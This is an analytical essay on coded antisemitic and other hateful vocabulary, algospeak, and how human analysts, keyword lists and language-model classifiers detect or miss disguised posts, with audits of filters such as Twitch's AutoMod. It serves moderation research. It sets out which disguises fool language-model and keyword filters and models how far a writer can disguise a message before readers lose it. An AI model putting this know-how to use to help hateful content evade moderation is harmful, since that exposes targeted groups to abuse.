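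This is a philosophical argument without measurements, but it makes a prediction: of two equally hateful terms, the more deniable one should travel further.

### Four terms from the forums

The closest thing to a test is Benzoni's *Lexical laundering* (2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism. Benzoni uses the term for the process by which fringe vocabulary enters mainstream speech while keeping its original meaning for an in-group. The institute gathered about 305,000 antisemitic posts for the study between September 2025 and March 2026, from more than 15 sites, including Reddit, YouTube, Bluesky, X and 4chan.

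The institute first searched for roughly 1,000 keywords. Only 30 to 50% of the matches were relevant, so a language model then classified every post, and the researchers checked its labels against samples that people had coded by hand. The model's F1 score was 0.87. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* in one number:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The score is high only if precision and recall are both high. A precision of 0.95 with a recall of 0.80 gives 0.87, and so does the reverse. But about 15,000 of the 305,000 posts would not belong in the collection if precision were 0.95, compared with about 61,000 if it were 0.80.

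About a quarter of the posts came from 4chan. Because of limits on exporting data, the institute kept only 20% of what it had collected there, and Benzoni estimates the site's real share at about 60%. In the 47,119 posts where one user abused another, a similar correction raises 4chan's share from 51% to 84%. Multiplying the 4chan posts by five and leaving the rest unchanged gives matching figures. But the institute also cut several other large sources to 20%, so 4chan's real share may be smaller than the corrected figures. Because platforms also differ greatly in how much they let researchers see, Benzoni treats the comparisons between them as rough proportions, not a ranking.

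The totals also depend on how antisemitism is defined. The model applied the working definition of the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance, an intergovernmental body. Several of that definition's examples concern Israel, and critics object that it can label harsh political criticism as antisemitism. A narrower definition would shrink the collection's category of anti-Zionist antisemitism. Barnes cites the legal scholar Robert Post, who argues that any definition of hate speech has to be justified by what it is supposed to achieve. A definition that suits a monitoring group may not suit a platform that deletes posts.

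Within this material Benzoni follows four terms, which represent four stages.

The first is a homophobic slur that 4chan users attach as a suffix to other words, including words for Jews. Nearly three-quarters of the uses of these antisemitic compounds were on 4chan. Gab, 8kun and Telegram, which are also popular with extremists, together had just over 1,000 uses. Benzoni argues that the compounds stayed mostly on 4chan because they have no harmless reading, so people who need deniability cannot use them.

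The second term, "gorillion", is an absurd number that Holocaust deniers use to mock the figure of six million murdered Jews. For years its use on forums was steady and low. In October 2023, as the war in Gaza began, its use rose sharply on X but stayed largely flat on 4chan. A term can evidently stay rare for years until an outside event gives people a reason to use it more.

The third term, "goyslop", combines "goy", the Hebrew and Yiddish word for a non-Jew, with "slop". It comes from a conspiracy theory on 4chan that Jewish elites spread unhealthy processed food to weaken everyone else. Until the end of 2023, it was used almost entirely on forums. In late 2025, its use surged on several platforms at once, especially on X.

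The word spread partly through wellness content. It became popular in the Make America Healthy Again movement, which already described processed food as a harm that elites inflict on the public, and Benzoni thinks this similar idea helped the word catch on. One health creator used it in 37 videos in six months, one of which drew 205,000 engagements. Many people who adopted the word seem to mean only junk food. On X, people also apply it to reality television, streaming and gambling apps.

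James Fishback, a candidate for governor of Florida, used the word at a campaign event to describe school cafeteria food, and the audience applauded. When questioned, he first claimed ignorance, then said he had used the word "because it was funny". He denies being antisemitic, but Benzoni cites reports that associate him with the Groypers, a far-right movement. It is unclear from the remark alone whether he used the word deliberately. The health creator's intent is similarly unclear, since the popular post also carried the hashtag "#noticer", a far-right term for someone who claims to see Jewish influence everywhere.

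The fourth case is the suffix "-maxxing", which comes from incel forums, communities of men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships. There, "looksmaxxing" meant improving one's appearance, sometimes by extreme surgery. Influencers turned it into general slang for self-improvement, and search interest peaked in early 2026. Extremists have since attached the now harmless suffix to words such as "Holocaust". Only the resulting compounds are hateful, so blocking the suffix would mostly remove ordinary posts about the gym.

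The contrast between the first and third cases fits the prediction about deniability, but it has at least two other possible explanations. Mainstream platforms filter well-known slurs, so the compounds may be rare there partly because software removed them before the institute could collect them. "Goyslop" may also have spread because it gave its new users a vivid word for something they already disliked, which a slur for Jews did not. Benzoni chose the four cases to illustrate stages he had already defined. A stronger test would be to collect a large batch of new forum terms, have people rate how deniable each one is, and track them all, including the many that fall out of use.

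### Exposure, replacement and survival

A coded term can become less useful to the people who coined it as it spreads. One X user complained that "goyslop" had become so popular with ordinary people that it had lost its original meaning. Once the word is widely used for fast food, committed antisemites can no longer use it to identify one another.

Wu, Kikkisetti and colleagues (2026), as summarized by Digital Hate Review, observe that users tend to replace a term once a moderation system has learned to flag it. But terms also change where there is hardly any moderation. In an October 2023 post that Melillo and colleagues found on an extremist platform, the writer uses an old acronym that calls for the murder of Jews and remarks that "the kids" now use a different one. That change seems to reflect fashion more than an attempt to avoid moderation. A platform that attributes every replacement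 to its filter will overestimate the filter's influence.

Some coded terms stay in use after their meaning has been exposed. Monitoring groups have explained "1488" many times, but "full 1488" still appeared in at least 20 posts in March 2024 on the platforms that Melillo and colleagues searched. Those platforms remove little, so people using the phrase had no need for deniability.

### How researchers find new terms

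Most searches for coded terms start with known ones. In keyword expansion, researchers collect posts that contain a known term, look for other unusual expressions in them, and search again with those. The American University project started with 46 terms from a glossary by the American Jewish Committee. Trained analysts read posts containing these terms and identified 24 more, which became the starting terms for the 2024 search.

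The project uses a program to do part of the reading. The program first looks for expressions that are frequent in a post but rare elsewhere. A standard formula for this multiplies the number of times a word appears in a post by log(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of posts and *n* is the number that contain the word. A word that occurs in every post scores zero, because log 1 is 0. A word that occurs twice in one post and appears in only 10 of 10,000 posts scores about 14, using natural logarithms. The program then compares the context of each high-scoring expression with the contexts of known antisemitic terms, and keeps the expressions whose contexts are similar.

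That comparison relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes for words based on the words that appear around them. Words used in similar ways get similar numbers. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini, 2025) uses embeddings to update lexicons of hateful words, which fall furthest behind when people start attacking a new community with new slurs.

Researchers can also compare how two communities use the same word. Taylor, Peignon and Chen (2017), in *Surfacing contextual hate speech words within social media*, look for code words in extremist communities, where the words originate. Among ordinary users, the nearest neighbours of "Skype" would be words such as "call" and "video". On a forum that has adopted the code, they would include slurs. A large difference makes the word a candidate, even though its spelling is ordinary. The method needs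 enough examples, and a new code has few. It also gets harder once a term has gone mainstream. Benzoni argues that software that judges posts by meaning will miss a term like "goyslop" because the word now appears in normal talk about food, though the study does not test any such software.

Melillo and colleagues set up a competition to find out what people and software each contribute. Three analysts read 100 posts for each seed term. One researcher worked with the software alone. In a third group, the software proposed terms and a single analyst vetted them. A term counted as a full success if it was antisemitic, was new or "emerging", and appeared in at least 20 posts the following month.

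| Group | Terms submitted | Full successes | Precision | Recall | F1 | Hours of human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 59 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 28 |
| Software | 129 | 15 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 45 |
| Software and analyst | 40 | 12 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 41 |

The mixed group had the best F1, but the three groups' lists overlapped little. Together they found 32 different successful terms, and the analysts and the software had none in common. The software was much better at finding coded language. The judges rated 11 of its 15 successful terms as coded, compared with 2 of the analysts' 10. The analysts could pick up on a passing remark, such as the one about the new acronym.

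The table makes the software look more precise than it was, because the analysts discarded all but 129 of its 815 terms before the scoring. Measured against the full list, its precision was below 2%. Some of its successes were also phrases such as "world order" and "jewish family", which might help an analyst find hateful posts but would be useless on a blocklist.

The recall figures are too high for every group, because the researchers could count only the terms that at least one group had found. The judges came from the analysts' own team. Every post in the competition contained one of the 24 seeds, so none of the three groups could find a code that never appeared alongside them. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's 1,000 keywords impose the same kind of limit on a larger scale.

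Hate that uses no special vocabulary is even harder to find this way. Digital Hate Review cites a study of 304 comments on two newspapers' sites that equated Israel's actions with Nazism. Only one comment made the comparison explicitly, while the rest used devices such as irony, analogy and coded language. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) reports on a review of 56 detection studies from 2017 to 2025, of which only 17 (30.4%) fully addressed implicit hate.

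Benzoni proposes tracking how words spread instead of what they mean. A platform could follow accounts that carry vocabulary from forums to larger sites, and treat a sudden rise in mainstream use of an old forum word as a warning. This could have flagged "gorillion" in 2023 and "goyslop" in 2025. It would presumably also flag a lot of harmless slang that spreads the same way, and the institute has not yet reported how often that happens.

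### Must blocklists always lag?

A list of exact expressions cannot include a word before someone coins it, so some delay between a word's first use and its listing is unavoidable. Benzoni makes the stronger claim that by the time anyone flags "goyslop", the next coinage is already emerging. The study does not report when any platform listed any of the terms it covers, so it does not measure the delay.

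The available dates are evidence against the claim in this case. "Goyslop" was one of the American University team's 24 seed terms by early March 2024, at least a year and a half before the surge that Benzoni dates to late 2025. A platform that had copied the team's list would have had the word well before it became mainstream. "Gorillion" was also on the list, but its rise on X had begun in October 2023, and Melillo and colleagues do not say when they added each term, so it is unclear whether they listed it before that rise.

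Operation Google published its code on an open message board, so a moderator could have added "Skype" to a list of flagged terms within days. But that would also have flagged everyone who mentioned a Skype video call.

Lists can also keep terms after people stop using them. In 2024 the judges at American University rated "JewJab" a full success, meaning an emerging term in current use. Two years later, members of the project cited it as an example of a term that had soon disappeared. A disused slur does little harm on a list if it has no other meaning, but an old code word such as "Skype" keeps causing false alarms when people use it in its ordinary sense.

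Measuring the delay properly requires at least three dates for each term: when it first appeared with its hidden meaning, when it began to spread beyond its first community, and when a given platform listed it. The first is hard to establish because early uses are rare and 4chan deletes old threads, and usually only the platform knows the last. Even an entry added quickly may not stay useful. Blocking "goyslop" in 2024 would have removed mostly posts by antisemites, but in 2026 the same entry would also remove complaints about school lunches.

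## How far a message can be disguised and still be understood

A disguise that gets a post past a filter can also hide its meaning from its intended readers. How much a writer can change before that happens depends on the kind of disguise and how much the readers already know.

### Eleven kinds of disguise

Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, sort disguises by what a reader has to do to recover the meaning. They ignore the writer's purpose and the post's subject, so a disguised word about grief and one about drugs can be the same type. They drew a first list from earlier classifications and linguistic theory, added types for posts that did not fit, and stopped when a fresh sample of 300 posts needed no new ones. The final list has 11 types, divided into 33 subtypes.

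The last two columns of the table show how often GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, detected that a post contained a disguise, first with no list of the kinds of disguise in its instructions and then with this list.

| Kind | What the reader has to do | Posts | Noticed without the list | Noticed with the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered spelling | Recognize the word despite changed characters | 151 | 80% | 94% |
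| Sound-alikes | Hear the word that the text sounds like | 331 | 65% | 76% |
| Abbreviations | Expand a familiar short form | 240 | 59% | 72% |
| Ciphers | Apply a fixed rule, such as numbers for letters | 63 | 59% | 95% |
| Reassigned signs | Know the new meaning of an ordinary expression | 128 | 56% | 71% |
| Word-building | Recognize the parts of a new word | 56 | 52% | 82% |
| Aliases | Know whom or what a nickname refers to | 29 | 62% | 100% |
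| Roundabout description | Infer what the writer is hinting at | 135 | 65% | 76% |
| Metaphor and association | Follow a comparison or a link between two things | 45 | 73% | 93% |
| Pictures and symbols | Interpret an emoji or other sign | 72 | 83% | 93% |
| Other languages and scripts | Translate or transliterate | 10 | 40% | 80% |

Readers need very different amounts of knowledge to understand these kinds of disguise. "Unalive" is a new word whose meaning is clear from its parts, so most people can understand it the first time they see it. "Googles" is an existing word given a hateful meaning, which readers need to have learned already. Some expressions take two steps to decode. In "161", the digits stand for the letters A, F and A, which stand for Anti-Fascist Action. Of the 1,737 disguised expressions the annotators marked, 14.8% combined kinds in this way.

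The annotators found at least one disguise in 44.8% of 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky. That share is far above normal because the researchers filled part of the sample by searching for likely terms. With the list, GPT-5.4 distinguished disguised posts from plain ones with 84.3% accuracy, up from 78.5%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained only one percentage point. The table somewhat overstates the list's benefit, since its rows are the same kinds of disguise that the instructions described. But GPT-5.4 also gained almost 12 points on 800 Chinese reviews that another team had collected and labelled.

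With the list, GPT-5.4 found more of the disguised expressions but also wrongly marked more undisguised ones. Of the expressions it marked as disguised, 71% were, down from 79% without the list. Firoozfar and colleagues warn that finding a disguise does not show that the post is harmful.

Giving a model a partial list can make it perform worse than giving it none, as GPT-5.4 did with two of the four older classifications. But in *Cracking the Code* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025), a shorter list of six kinds helped small models, now old, detect implicit hate speech in both Chinese and English. The list includes irony, which can turn a compliment into an insult without any coded term.

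### Choosing how much to change

*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) starts from Herbert Clark's account of conversation as joint work, in which speakers shape what they say for their addressees, bystanders may also be listening, and everyone tries to keep the shared effort low. For a writer of algospeak, the addressees are people and the bystander is the filter, and every alteration means more effort for the addressees.

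Let *d* be the number of altered words. *U*(*d*) is understandability, the share of readers who recover the meaning, and *D*(*d*) is detectability, the probability that the filter flags the post. Both fall as *d* rises. Fillies and colleagues model understandability as an S-shaped curve:

*U*(*d*) = 1 / (1 + exp(*α*(*d* − *β*)))

Here *α* sets how steeply understanding falls, and *β* is the number of altered words at which half the readers are lost. Common ground enters through *β*, which is larger for readers who share more of the writer's references. The evader chooses the *d* that maximizes

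*U*(*d*) × (1 − *D*(*d*)).

If the filter's decision is independent of whether a given reader would understand the post, this product is the share of readers who both see and understand the message.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *D* = 1/(1 + exp(1.5(*d* − 2.7))), so the filter misses half the posts when 2.7 words are altered. Let *α* be 2 for everyone, and let *β* be 1 for outsiders and 4 for insiders.

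| Altered words | Filter flags the post | Outsiders understand | Outsiders reached | Insiders understand | Insiders reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 88% | 1.5% | 100% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 93% | 50% | 3.6% | 100% | 7.2% |
| 2 | 74% | 12% | 3.1% | 98% | 25% |
| 3 | 39% | 2% | 1.1% | 88% | 54% |
| 4 | 12% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 50% | 44% |
| 5 | 3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 12% | 12% |

A writer can reach at most about 4% of outsiders, by altering one word, but can reach 54% of insiders by altering three. The filter is the same in both cases, so the fifteenfold difference comes entirely from the insiders' common ground with the writer.

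If *d* could take any value, the best choice would satisfy 1.5 × *D* = 2 × (1 − *U*). The left side is the proportional gain in the chance of surviving the filter from a little more disguise, and the right side is the proportional loss of readers. The two sides are equal at about 3.3 words for insiders and 1.3 for outsiders. Fillies and colleagues expect the best choice to lie just below *β*, which is true for insiders. But the filter catches nearly all messages with milder disguises, so the best choice for outsiders is above *β*, where most readers no longer understand the message.

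The researchers assume that a malicious writer on a large platform wants as many people as possible to understand the message. The writer can sometimes reach the most people by writing for a minority that shares a code. In an example with 100 insiders who know the code and 900 outsiders, a message with one altered word is understood by about 40 people, while a message with three altered words is understood by about 64, of whom 54 are insiders.

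A better filter can also help a platform without catching every post, because the posts that get through are harder to read. If the filter missed half the posts at four altered words instead of 2.7, the writer's best choice would be to alter four words, and the share of insiders reached would fall from 54% to 25%.

The model places all alterations on one scale, although a misspelling and a code word are different kinds of change. It also holds *β* fixed, although *β* rises as readers learn a term.

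### Language models as filter and reader

To test whether both curves fall, Fillies and colleagues wrote 20 sentences of 10 to 15 words, each containing a common piece of COVID-19 misinformation. OpenAI's GPT-4o picked out the six words in each sentence that most influenced its decision to classify the sentence as misinformation. A researcher then altered words in order of importance, at five levels from about 10% to about 50% of the sentence. The researcher used seven strategies, including misspellings, sound-alikes, abbreviations, emojis, paraphrases and code words, which produced 700 altered sentences.

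Seven language models then judged whether each sentence contained misinformation, as a filter would, and tried to restore the altered words, as a reader would. A restoration counted as correct if it was at least 95% similar to the original. As more words were altered, detection fell significantly in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and strategy, and understanding fell significantly in 33.

The type of disguise mattered more than the model. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, failed to flag half the sentences once about 2.7 words were replaced with code words, compared with 4.4 words for paraphrases. But after a single code word, it could restore the original only 40% of the time, so code words hid the message from the reader sooner than from the filter. With simple misspellings, it still flagged over 80% of the sentences at the highest level and could restore most of the words.

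The other six models also lost the meaning of code words before they stopped flagging the sentences. The outsiders in the invented example did the same, and the models were in a similar position, since a researcher had made up the substitutions and no community shared them. The experiment had no insiders, so it does not measure how far common ground moves the curve.

The paper's exact figures are uncertain. GPT-4o-mini's detection threshold is 2.71 code words in one table and 3.70 in another. The tables also mark 45 and 34 declines as significant, while the text gives 42 and 33. Neither discrepancy changes the direction of the results.

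A bigger limitation is that the readers were language models. A person may understand that a sentence warns against masks without being able to restore each altered word, and the 95% rule would count that as a failure. COVID-19 misinformation is also an unusual subject, because a model can compare the sentence with widely published facts, while a hateful post may contain no factual claim to check. Newer models have replaced all seven that the researchers tested.

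Some respellings and abbreviations stopped several models from flagging sentences, even though the models could still restore the original words. Fillies and colleagues suggest that a disguise can disrupt the patterns a detector relies on while leaving enough of the text intact to reconstruct the words. A platform might therefore have the model decode a post before judging it.

### What context gives away

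That experiment altered the most informative words in short sentences, but real posts often contain other clues to their meaning. In *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026) took 80 tweets about opioids and 80 that used the same words innocently, such as "smack" for a blow. They replaced each slang word with the name of a Pokémon to imitate a code that would be new to any model.

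Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, still recognized an average of 58.7% of the altered opioid tweets, while a word list from the US Drug Enforcement Administration found only 10%. When the models flagged a tweet, they were right 98.1% of the time. The test may have included some tweets the researchers used to choose the models' instructions, which could have raised the scores a little.

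Recognizing that a tweet is about drugs is easier than restoring the missing word, and for many moderation rules, knowing the topic is enough. A new code word therefore protects its user less than its novelty suggests, unless the writer also disguises the rest of the sentence, in which case fewer readers will understand it.

The models sometimes identified opioid references that the human labeller had missed. In another part of the study, all four flagged a tweet that the labeller had marked as unrelated to opioids. The tweet mentioned a company that used to make codeine cough syrup, and after rechecking it, Carpenter and colleagues concluded that the models were probably right.

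Context helps less when a whole community has developed its own vocabulary. For *IYKYK* (2025), de Kock, Talat and colleagues collected 19.4 million posts from Incels, a misogynistic forum, and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. Doctoral researchers who specialize in these groups judged 3,050 candidate words from each forum and accepted 1,401 as in-group language on Incels and 399 on Stormfront. Meta's Llama 3.3 was the best of seven open models at identifying these words, with F1 scores of 80.0% for Incels and 64.4% for Stormfront.

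Part of the gap arises because Incels users keep attaching the same few elements, such as "-cel" and "-maxx", to new words. Without the words built from these elements, the best score for Incels fell to 71.0%.

The researchers then asked Llama 3.3 to define words that the experts had accepted. It correctly defined 44.7% of the Incels terms when given only the word and a definition of in-group language, and 90.3% when also given the forum's name and ideology and ten posts that used the word.

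The same help brought the model to only 73.5% on Stormfront, where users rely more on acronyms and symbols. The model may be able to infer from ten posts containing "KLASP" that it is a friendly sign-off, but it can't infer that it stands for "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle". The examples can also mislead the model. "Apache" is a transphobic joke on these forums, but all ten posts the model was given were about actual helicopters.

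Outsiders can thus collect some of the common ground. A moderator with ten good examples of a term can give a model much of what insiders know, though few examples exist when a code is new.

### Disguises that people read easily

People writing in Chinese can disguise a word in many ways and still be understood, because many characters sound alike and most are made of smaller visible parts. Some Chinese-speaking customers on Google Maps hide complaints from business owners and translation software this way. One review reads "Newspaper eat". In Mandarin that would be "bào chī", which sounds like a hurried "bù hǎo chī", or "not tasty".

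Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, built a set of 7,744 Chinese reviews of American businesses, 900 of them coded. Such reviews are rare, and the researchers found just 19 when they read 5,391 restaurant reviews without searching for known codes. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the best model at spotting coded reviews in the full set, with an F1 of 0.78. Gemini-2.5-Flash found 92% of the coded reviews, but a third of the reviews it flagged were not coded.

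The codes also made the models worse at judging a review's sentiment. When GPT-5-mini guessed how many stars the writer had given, its mean squared error was 0.52 on plain reviews and 0.68 on coded ones. The error fell to 0.55 when the researchers replaced the codes with their plain meanings. The same replacement did not help DeepSeek-V3.2, so failing to understand the codes was not its only difficulty.

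Of the 184 different coded expressions in the reviews, 111 appeared only once. Wan and colleagues argue that the funny, easily recognized ones spread, while the obscure ones take more effort to understand. The most obscure reviews, 47 in all, consisted of strings from which the researchers could recover no meaning. DeepSeek-V3.2 identified these reviews more reliably than any other kind. Such a review hides its message from everyone, including the people it was presumably meant for, but makes it obvious that something is hidden.

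A sound-alike that forms a normal sentence is much harder to notice. In Chinese, "This building is sheltered from the wind" can stand for "This idiot has gone crazy". For *Lost in Pronunciation*, Guo, He and colleagues (2025) collected 500 comments with sound-alike substitutions from the social network RedNote, half of them offensive. Three native speakers agreed closely on which comments were offensive, though the researchers had already removed those that were unclear without context. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, found 54.4% of the offensive comments and had an F1 of 0.672.

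Models did worse when asked to reason step by step. GPT-4o's recall fell from 43.6% to 37.2%, and in the example about the building, its response treated the sentence as a harmless one about shelter from the wind. Guo and colleagues raised its recall to 50.0% by adding the pronunciation in Latin letters, which helped it detect the second meaning that human readers hear almost automatically.

More recent models have the same weakness with altered shapes. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (all since superseded), on Chinese characters split into their components or rebuilt from similar-looking foreign symbols. Two people who saw the altered characters one at a time, without context, identified 99.13% correctly. The researchers had kept only alterations they could still read themselves, so a high human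 score was to be expected.

Of the decisions the models got right on the unaltered text, only 75.7% stayed right when the text was disguised. The share of harmful items they missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the share of harmless items they wrongly flagged rose by 4.7 points. Overall accuracy fell by only 5.0 points, which means that many wrong decisions also became right. The disguise seems to have made the models more erratic as well as less able to detect harm.

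Changing the words that carried the harmful meaning hurt the models' performance more than changing the words around them, and changing both hurt it most. Warning the models that the text might be disguised barely helped. For example, when the disguise used foreign symbols and the models received the input as text, the share of originally correct decisions that remained correct was 76.2% without the warning and 77.6% with it.

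Wang and colleagues also had the models copy out the visible text, restore the intended message and then judge it. The first error could occur at any of the three steps. In more than a quarter of cases, the model restored the message well enough but still chose the wrong label. Much of this mislabelling has little to do with disguise, since the models matched the reference labels on only about 65% of unaltered inputs in the most carefully balanced part of the test. Decoding a post before judging it, as the COVID-19 experiment suggests, would therefore solve only part of the problem.

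### A pattern with no readers

The designer of an adversarial patch, a printed pattern computed to fool a vision model, has no such audience. Nobody needs to recover a message from the pattern on a shirt, so it can look like nonsense to everyone who sees it. In the model above, the designer can ignore *U* and only has to make *D* as small as possible. The limits are physical: the colours a printer can produce, the way cloth folds, and the distance, angle and light at which a camera records the pattern.

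## What evasion and stricter filters cost ordinary speakers

People also disguise words when they have nothing harmful to say. In early 2025 The Pelvic People, a sexual health company, posted an Instagram reel with the words "Did you know sx isn't supposed to hurt?" QOSHE's *Sex Educators Are Self-Censoring Online to Avoid Content Bans. Does it Work?* (2026) describes similar spellings on the company's page and others like it, where educators fear that spelling the words normally will get their posts penalized or removed.

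In TELUS International's *Survey* (2022), 30% of 1,000 Americans, and 41% of those aged 18 to 24, said they had used algospeak, such as emojis or substitute words. TELUS sells moderation services, so it has a reason to stress the problem. Its published figures do not separate harmless uses from harassment, but hate speech is rare, so most of these users were presumably posting something else.

### Guessing at the rules

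In the summer of 2022, three researchers interviewed 19 TikTok creators who altered words in videos on subjects such as sex education, autism, books and pole dancing. The researchers found the creators by searching for known algospeak, so the interviews help explain why people use it but don't show how many do. Most of the creators believed that TikTok scanned for keywords and ignored context. One, who made educational videos about sexual assault, said TikTok had removed a video for harassment because the word "harassment" was written on it. Another felt the need to disguise "white" even when naming a favourite colour.

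If these creators were right about the filter, altering the word made its decisions more accurate, because it kept up sex education videos that TikTok's rules allowed but the software would have removed. The same change causes an error when a hateful writer uses it to keep up a post that the rules prohibit.

In *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (Yates, 2024), the anthropologist Kendra Calhoun explains that TikTok publishes no statistics on whose posts it suppresses. Outsiders therefore cannot check how often creators were right about being suppressed. Calhoun's research found that people of all backgrounds altered words, but those who most feared suppression came mainly from marginalized groups. Some of their terms have since become signs of belonging. "Le dollar bean" began when TikTok's text-to-speech voice misread "le$bean", a disguised spelling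 of "lesbian". Lesbian users adopted it as a name for themselves, so it can stay in use even after the filter changes.

People sometimes use coded language to evade a filter that may not exist. BBC News' *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025) describes Americans who called protests against immigration raids a "music festival" in their posts because they expected platforms to suppress news of the protests. The linguist Adam Aleksic found no evidence of this suppression. The coded videos became more popular than the plain ones because viewers enjoyed being in on the joke, and that popularity then convinced people that the censorship was real.

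YouTube, Meta and TikTok all deny keeping lists of forbidden words. Their users have some reason for suspicion, since Meta openly reduced the reach of political content between 2023 and 2025, and, according to documents leaked in 2019, TikTok instructed moderators to suppress videos by people who looked poor or disabled. But a creator whose video fails usually can't tell whether the platform suppressed it over a word or viewers just found it dull. Avoiding a word unnecessarily can make a video harder to understand. The comedian Alex Pearlman began calling the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein "the Island Man" after TikTok removed several of his videos, and says that much of the audience won't know whom he means.

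### Altered captions in Chinese film summaries

For the largest count of this behaviour, *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, Zhao (2026) collected 200,913 videos from 96 YouTube channels that retell film plots in Chinese. Creators print captions on the picture, and many replace part of a sensitive word in the captions with Latin letters while the narrator says the word normally. At least 73 of the channels also operate on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, where they are usually much more popular.

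Zhao used GPT-4o to find altered words, checked its suggestions by hand, and compiled a dictionary of 2,067 altered terms. About 80% of the channels and 15% of the videos contained at least one. But across all topics, creators altered only about 2.7% of the occurrences of sensitive words in the dictionary.

| Topic | Times altered | Share of occurrences altered |
|---|---|---|
| Killing | 20,802 | 5.5% |
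| Poison and drugs | 4,693 | 4.3% |
| Weapons | 6,022 | 3.5% |
| Death | 18,097 | 3.2% |
| Police | 8,391 | 3.2% |
| Sex | 1,586 | 2.7% |
| "Most", "first" and similar words | 10,082 | 1.8% |
| Money | 2,677 | 1.1% |

Most of these words are hard to avoid when retelling a crime film. The oddest ones are "most" and "first". Chinese advertising law prohibits absolute claims such as "the best", and Douyin warns its merchants about them. A Douyin vice president has said that the restriction does not apply to ordinary users, but film narrators disguise the words anyway. They disguise 3.0% of occurrences in videos that contain an advertisement, compared with 2.2% in other videos the same channels posted on the same day. So they seem to know that the rule comes from advertising law, but do not trust the platform to apply it only to advertising.

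To see whether the original words would have caused trouble, Zhao restored them in a 5% sample of the captions and ran the text through Cizhua and Check51, two commercial tools that creators use to check scripts before posting. At least one tool flagged 61 of the 171 altered words, or 36%. The tools also produced thousands of warnings, mostly about words the creators had left unaltered. The words that creators altered and the words that the tools flagged covered the same general topics, mainly violence and exaggeration, but most of the individual words differed.

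The 36% does not measure how many of the words a platform would have penalized, because neither tool is Douyin's own filter and the tools' makers may exaggerate risks to look useful. Film summaries also contain more violence than most videos, which is partly why Zhao chose them. But the count leaves out emojis, skipped words and code words, so it understates how much creators disguise. The study also suggests that one platform's rules can affect speech on another. Creators who post the same video everywhere tend to write it for the strictest site, so viewers on YouTube read captions written with Douyin in mind.

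### What Twitch blocked and what it missed

Creators' fears are weak evidence about filters, so researchers sometimes test filters directly. AutoMod, the moderation software on the live-streaming site Twitch, holds suspect chat messages until the streamer or a moderator approves or rejects them. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod with more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets.

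They set up streams that only they could see. One bot posted comments, pausing to stay within Twitch's limits. A second bot recorded whatever appeared in the chat, and a third received Twitch's notice of each message that AutoMod held, including the words that triggered it. Some messages reached neither the second bot nor the third. Most of these contained slurs, and the researchers suspect that a site-wide filter removed them before they got to AutoMod. They sent about 300,000 messages between December 2024 and January 2025, and needed 30 accounts because Twitch banned their bots so often.

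The table gives results with all four of AutoMod's discrimination filters at their strictest setting.

| Dataset | Hateful messages caught | Other messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Social media posts | 19% | 9% |
| Messages people wrote to fool hate detectors | 41% | 41% |
| Implicit hate generated by GPT-3 | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit hate from Twitter | 6% | 3% |
| All four | 22% | 16% |

AutoMod blocked the same share of hateful and harmless messages among those written to fool detectors, so a block gave no indication of whether a message was hateful. For the social media posts, the researchers counted a post as hateful only if every annotator found it offensive, so some of the 9% may be posts that most annotators would have wanted blocked.

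The results depended heavily on word choice. Shukla and colleagues took 110 hateful posts that AutoMod had missed, none of which contained a slur, and replaced the name of the targeted group with a slur for that group. AutoMod then caught all 110.

The researchers then tested harmless uses of sensitive words. Twitch's guidelines allow some otherwise forbidden words when the speaker clearly means to empower or show affection. The researchers picked 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs and had GPT-4o put them into supportive or educational sentences, such as "All LGBTQ people should live freely and authentically in their own way". AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at its middle setting and 98.5% at its strictest. Moving from the middle setting to the strictest raised the share of implicit hate from Twitter that it caught only from 6.3% to 6.4%.

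In a third test, GPT-4o wrote sentences around 50 sensitive phrases, first with normal spelling and then with six kinds of alteration. AutoMod caught every phrase when it was spelled normally, but only 0% to 42% of the altered ones, depending on the kind of alteration. It did better with a few notorious slurs, which it recognized in every form except reversed letters. Malicious users can exploit this weakness, as the researchers point out. The test also shows why an innocent person would learn to misspell, because the researchers asked GPT-4o only for meaningful sentences, not hateful ones. A supportive message containing a sensitive word almost never got through, and a small change to the word would often have been enough to avoid the filter.

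AutoMod also evaluated each message separately. When the researchers mixed 100 harmless messages with 100 hateful ones, it blocked the same 35 hateful messages as before.

The audit covers only isolated English messages on one platform, and two of its four datasets were written for research. Real chat is full of game slang and replies to what is happening on screen, so the true rates could be quite different. The 98.5% figure applies to phrases chosen for being sensitive and is a poor guide to ordinary messages. A moderator can release a blocked message, though in a fast chat the conversation may have moved on by then. Shukla and colleagues told Twitch about the results before publishing them, and the company may have changed the software since.

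### When most disguised posts are innocent

If a filter misses altered words, a platform might treat the alteration as suspicious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of 100,000 posts are hateful. Writers disguise a word in 40% of the hateful posts and 2% of the others.

| | Hateful posts | Other posts |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 300 | 99,700 |
| With a disguised word | 120 | 1,994 |
| Without one | 180 | 97,706 |

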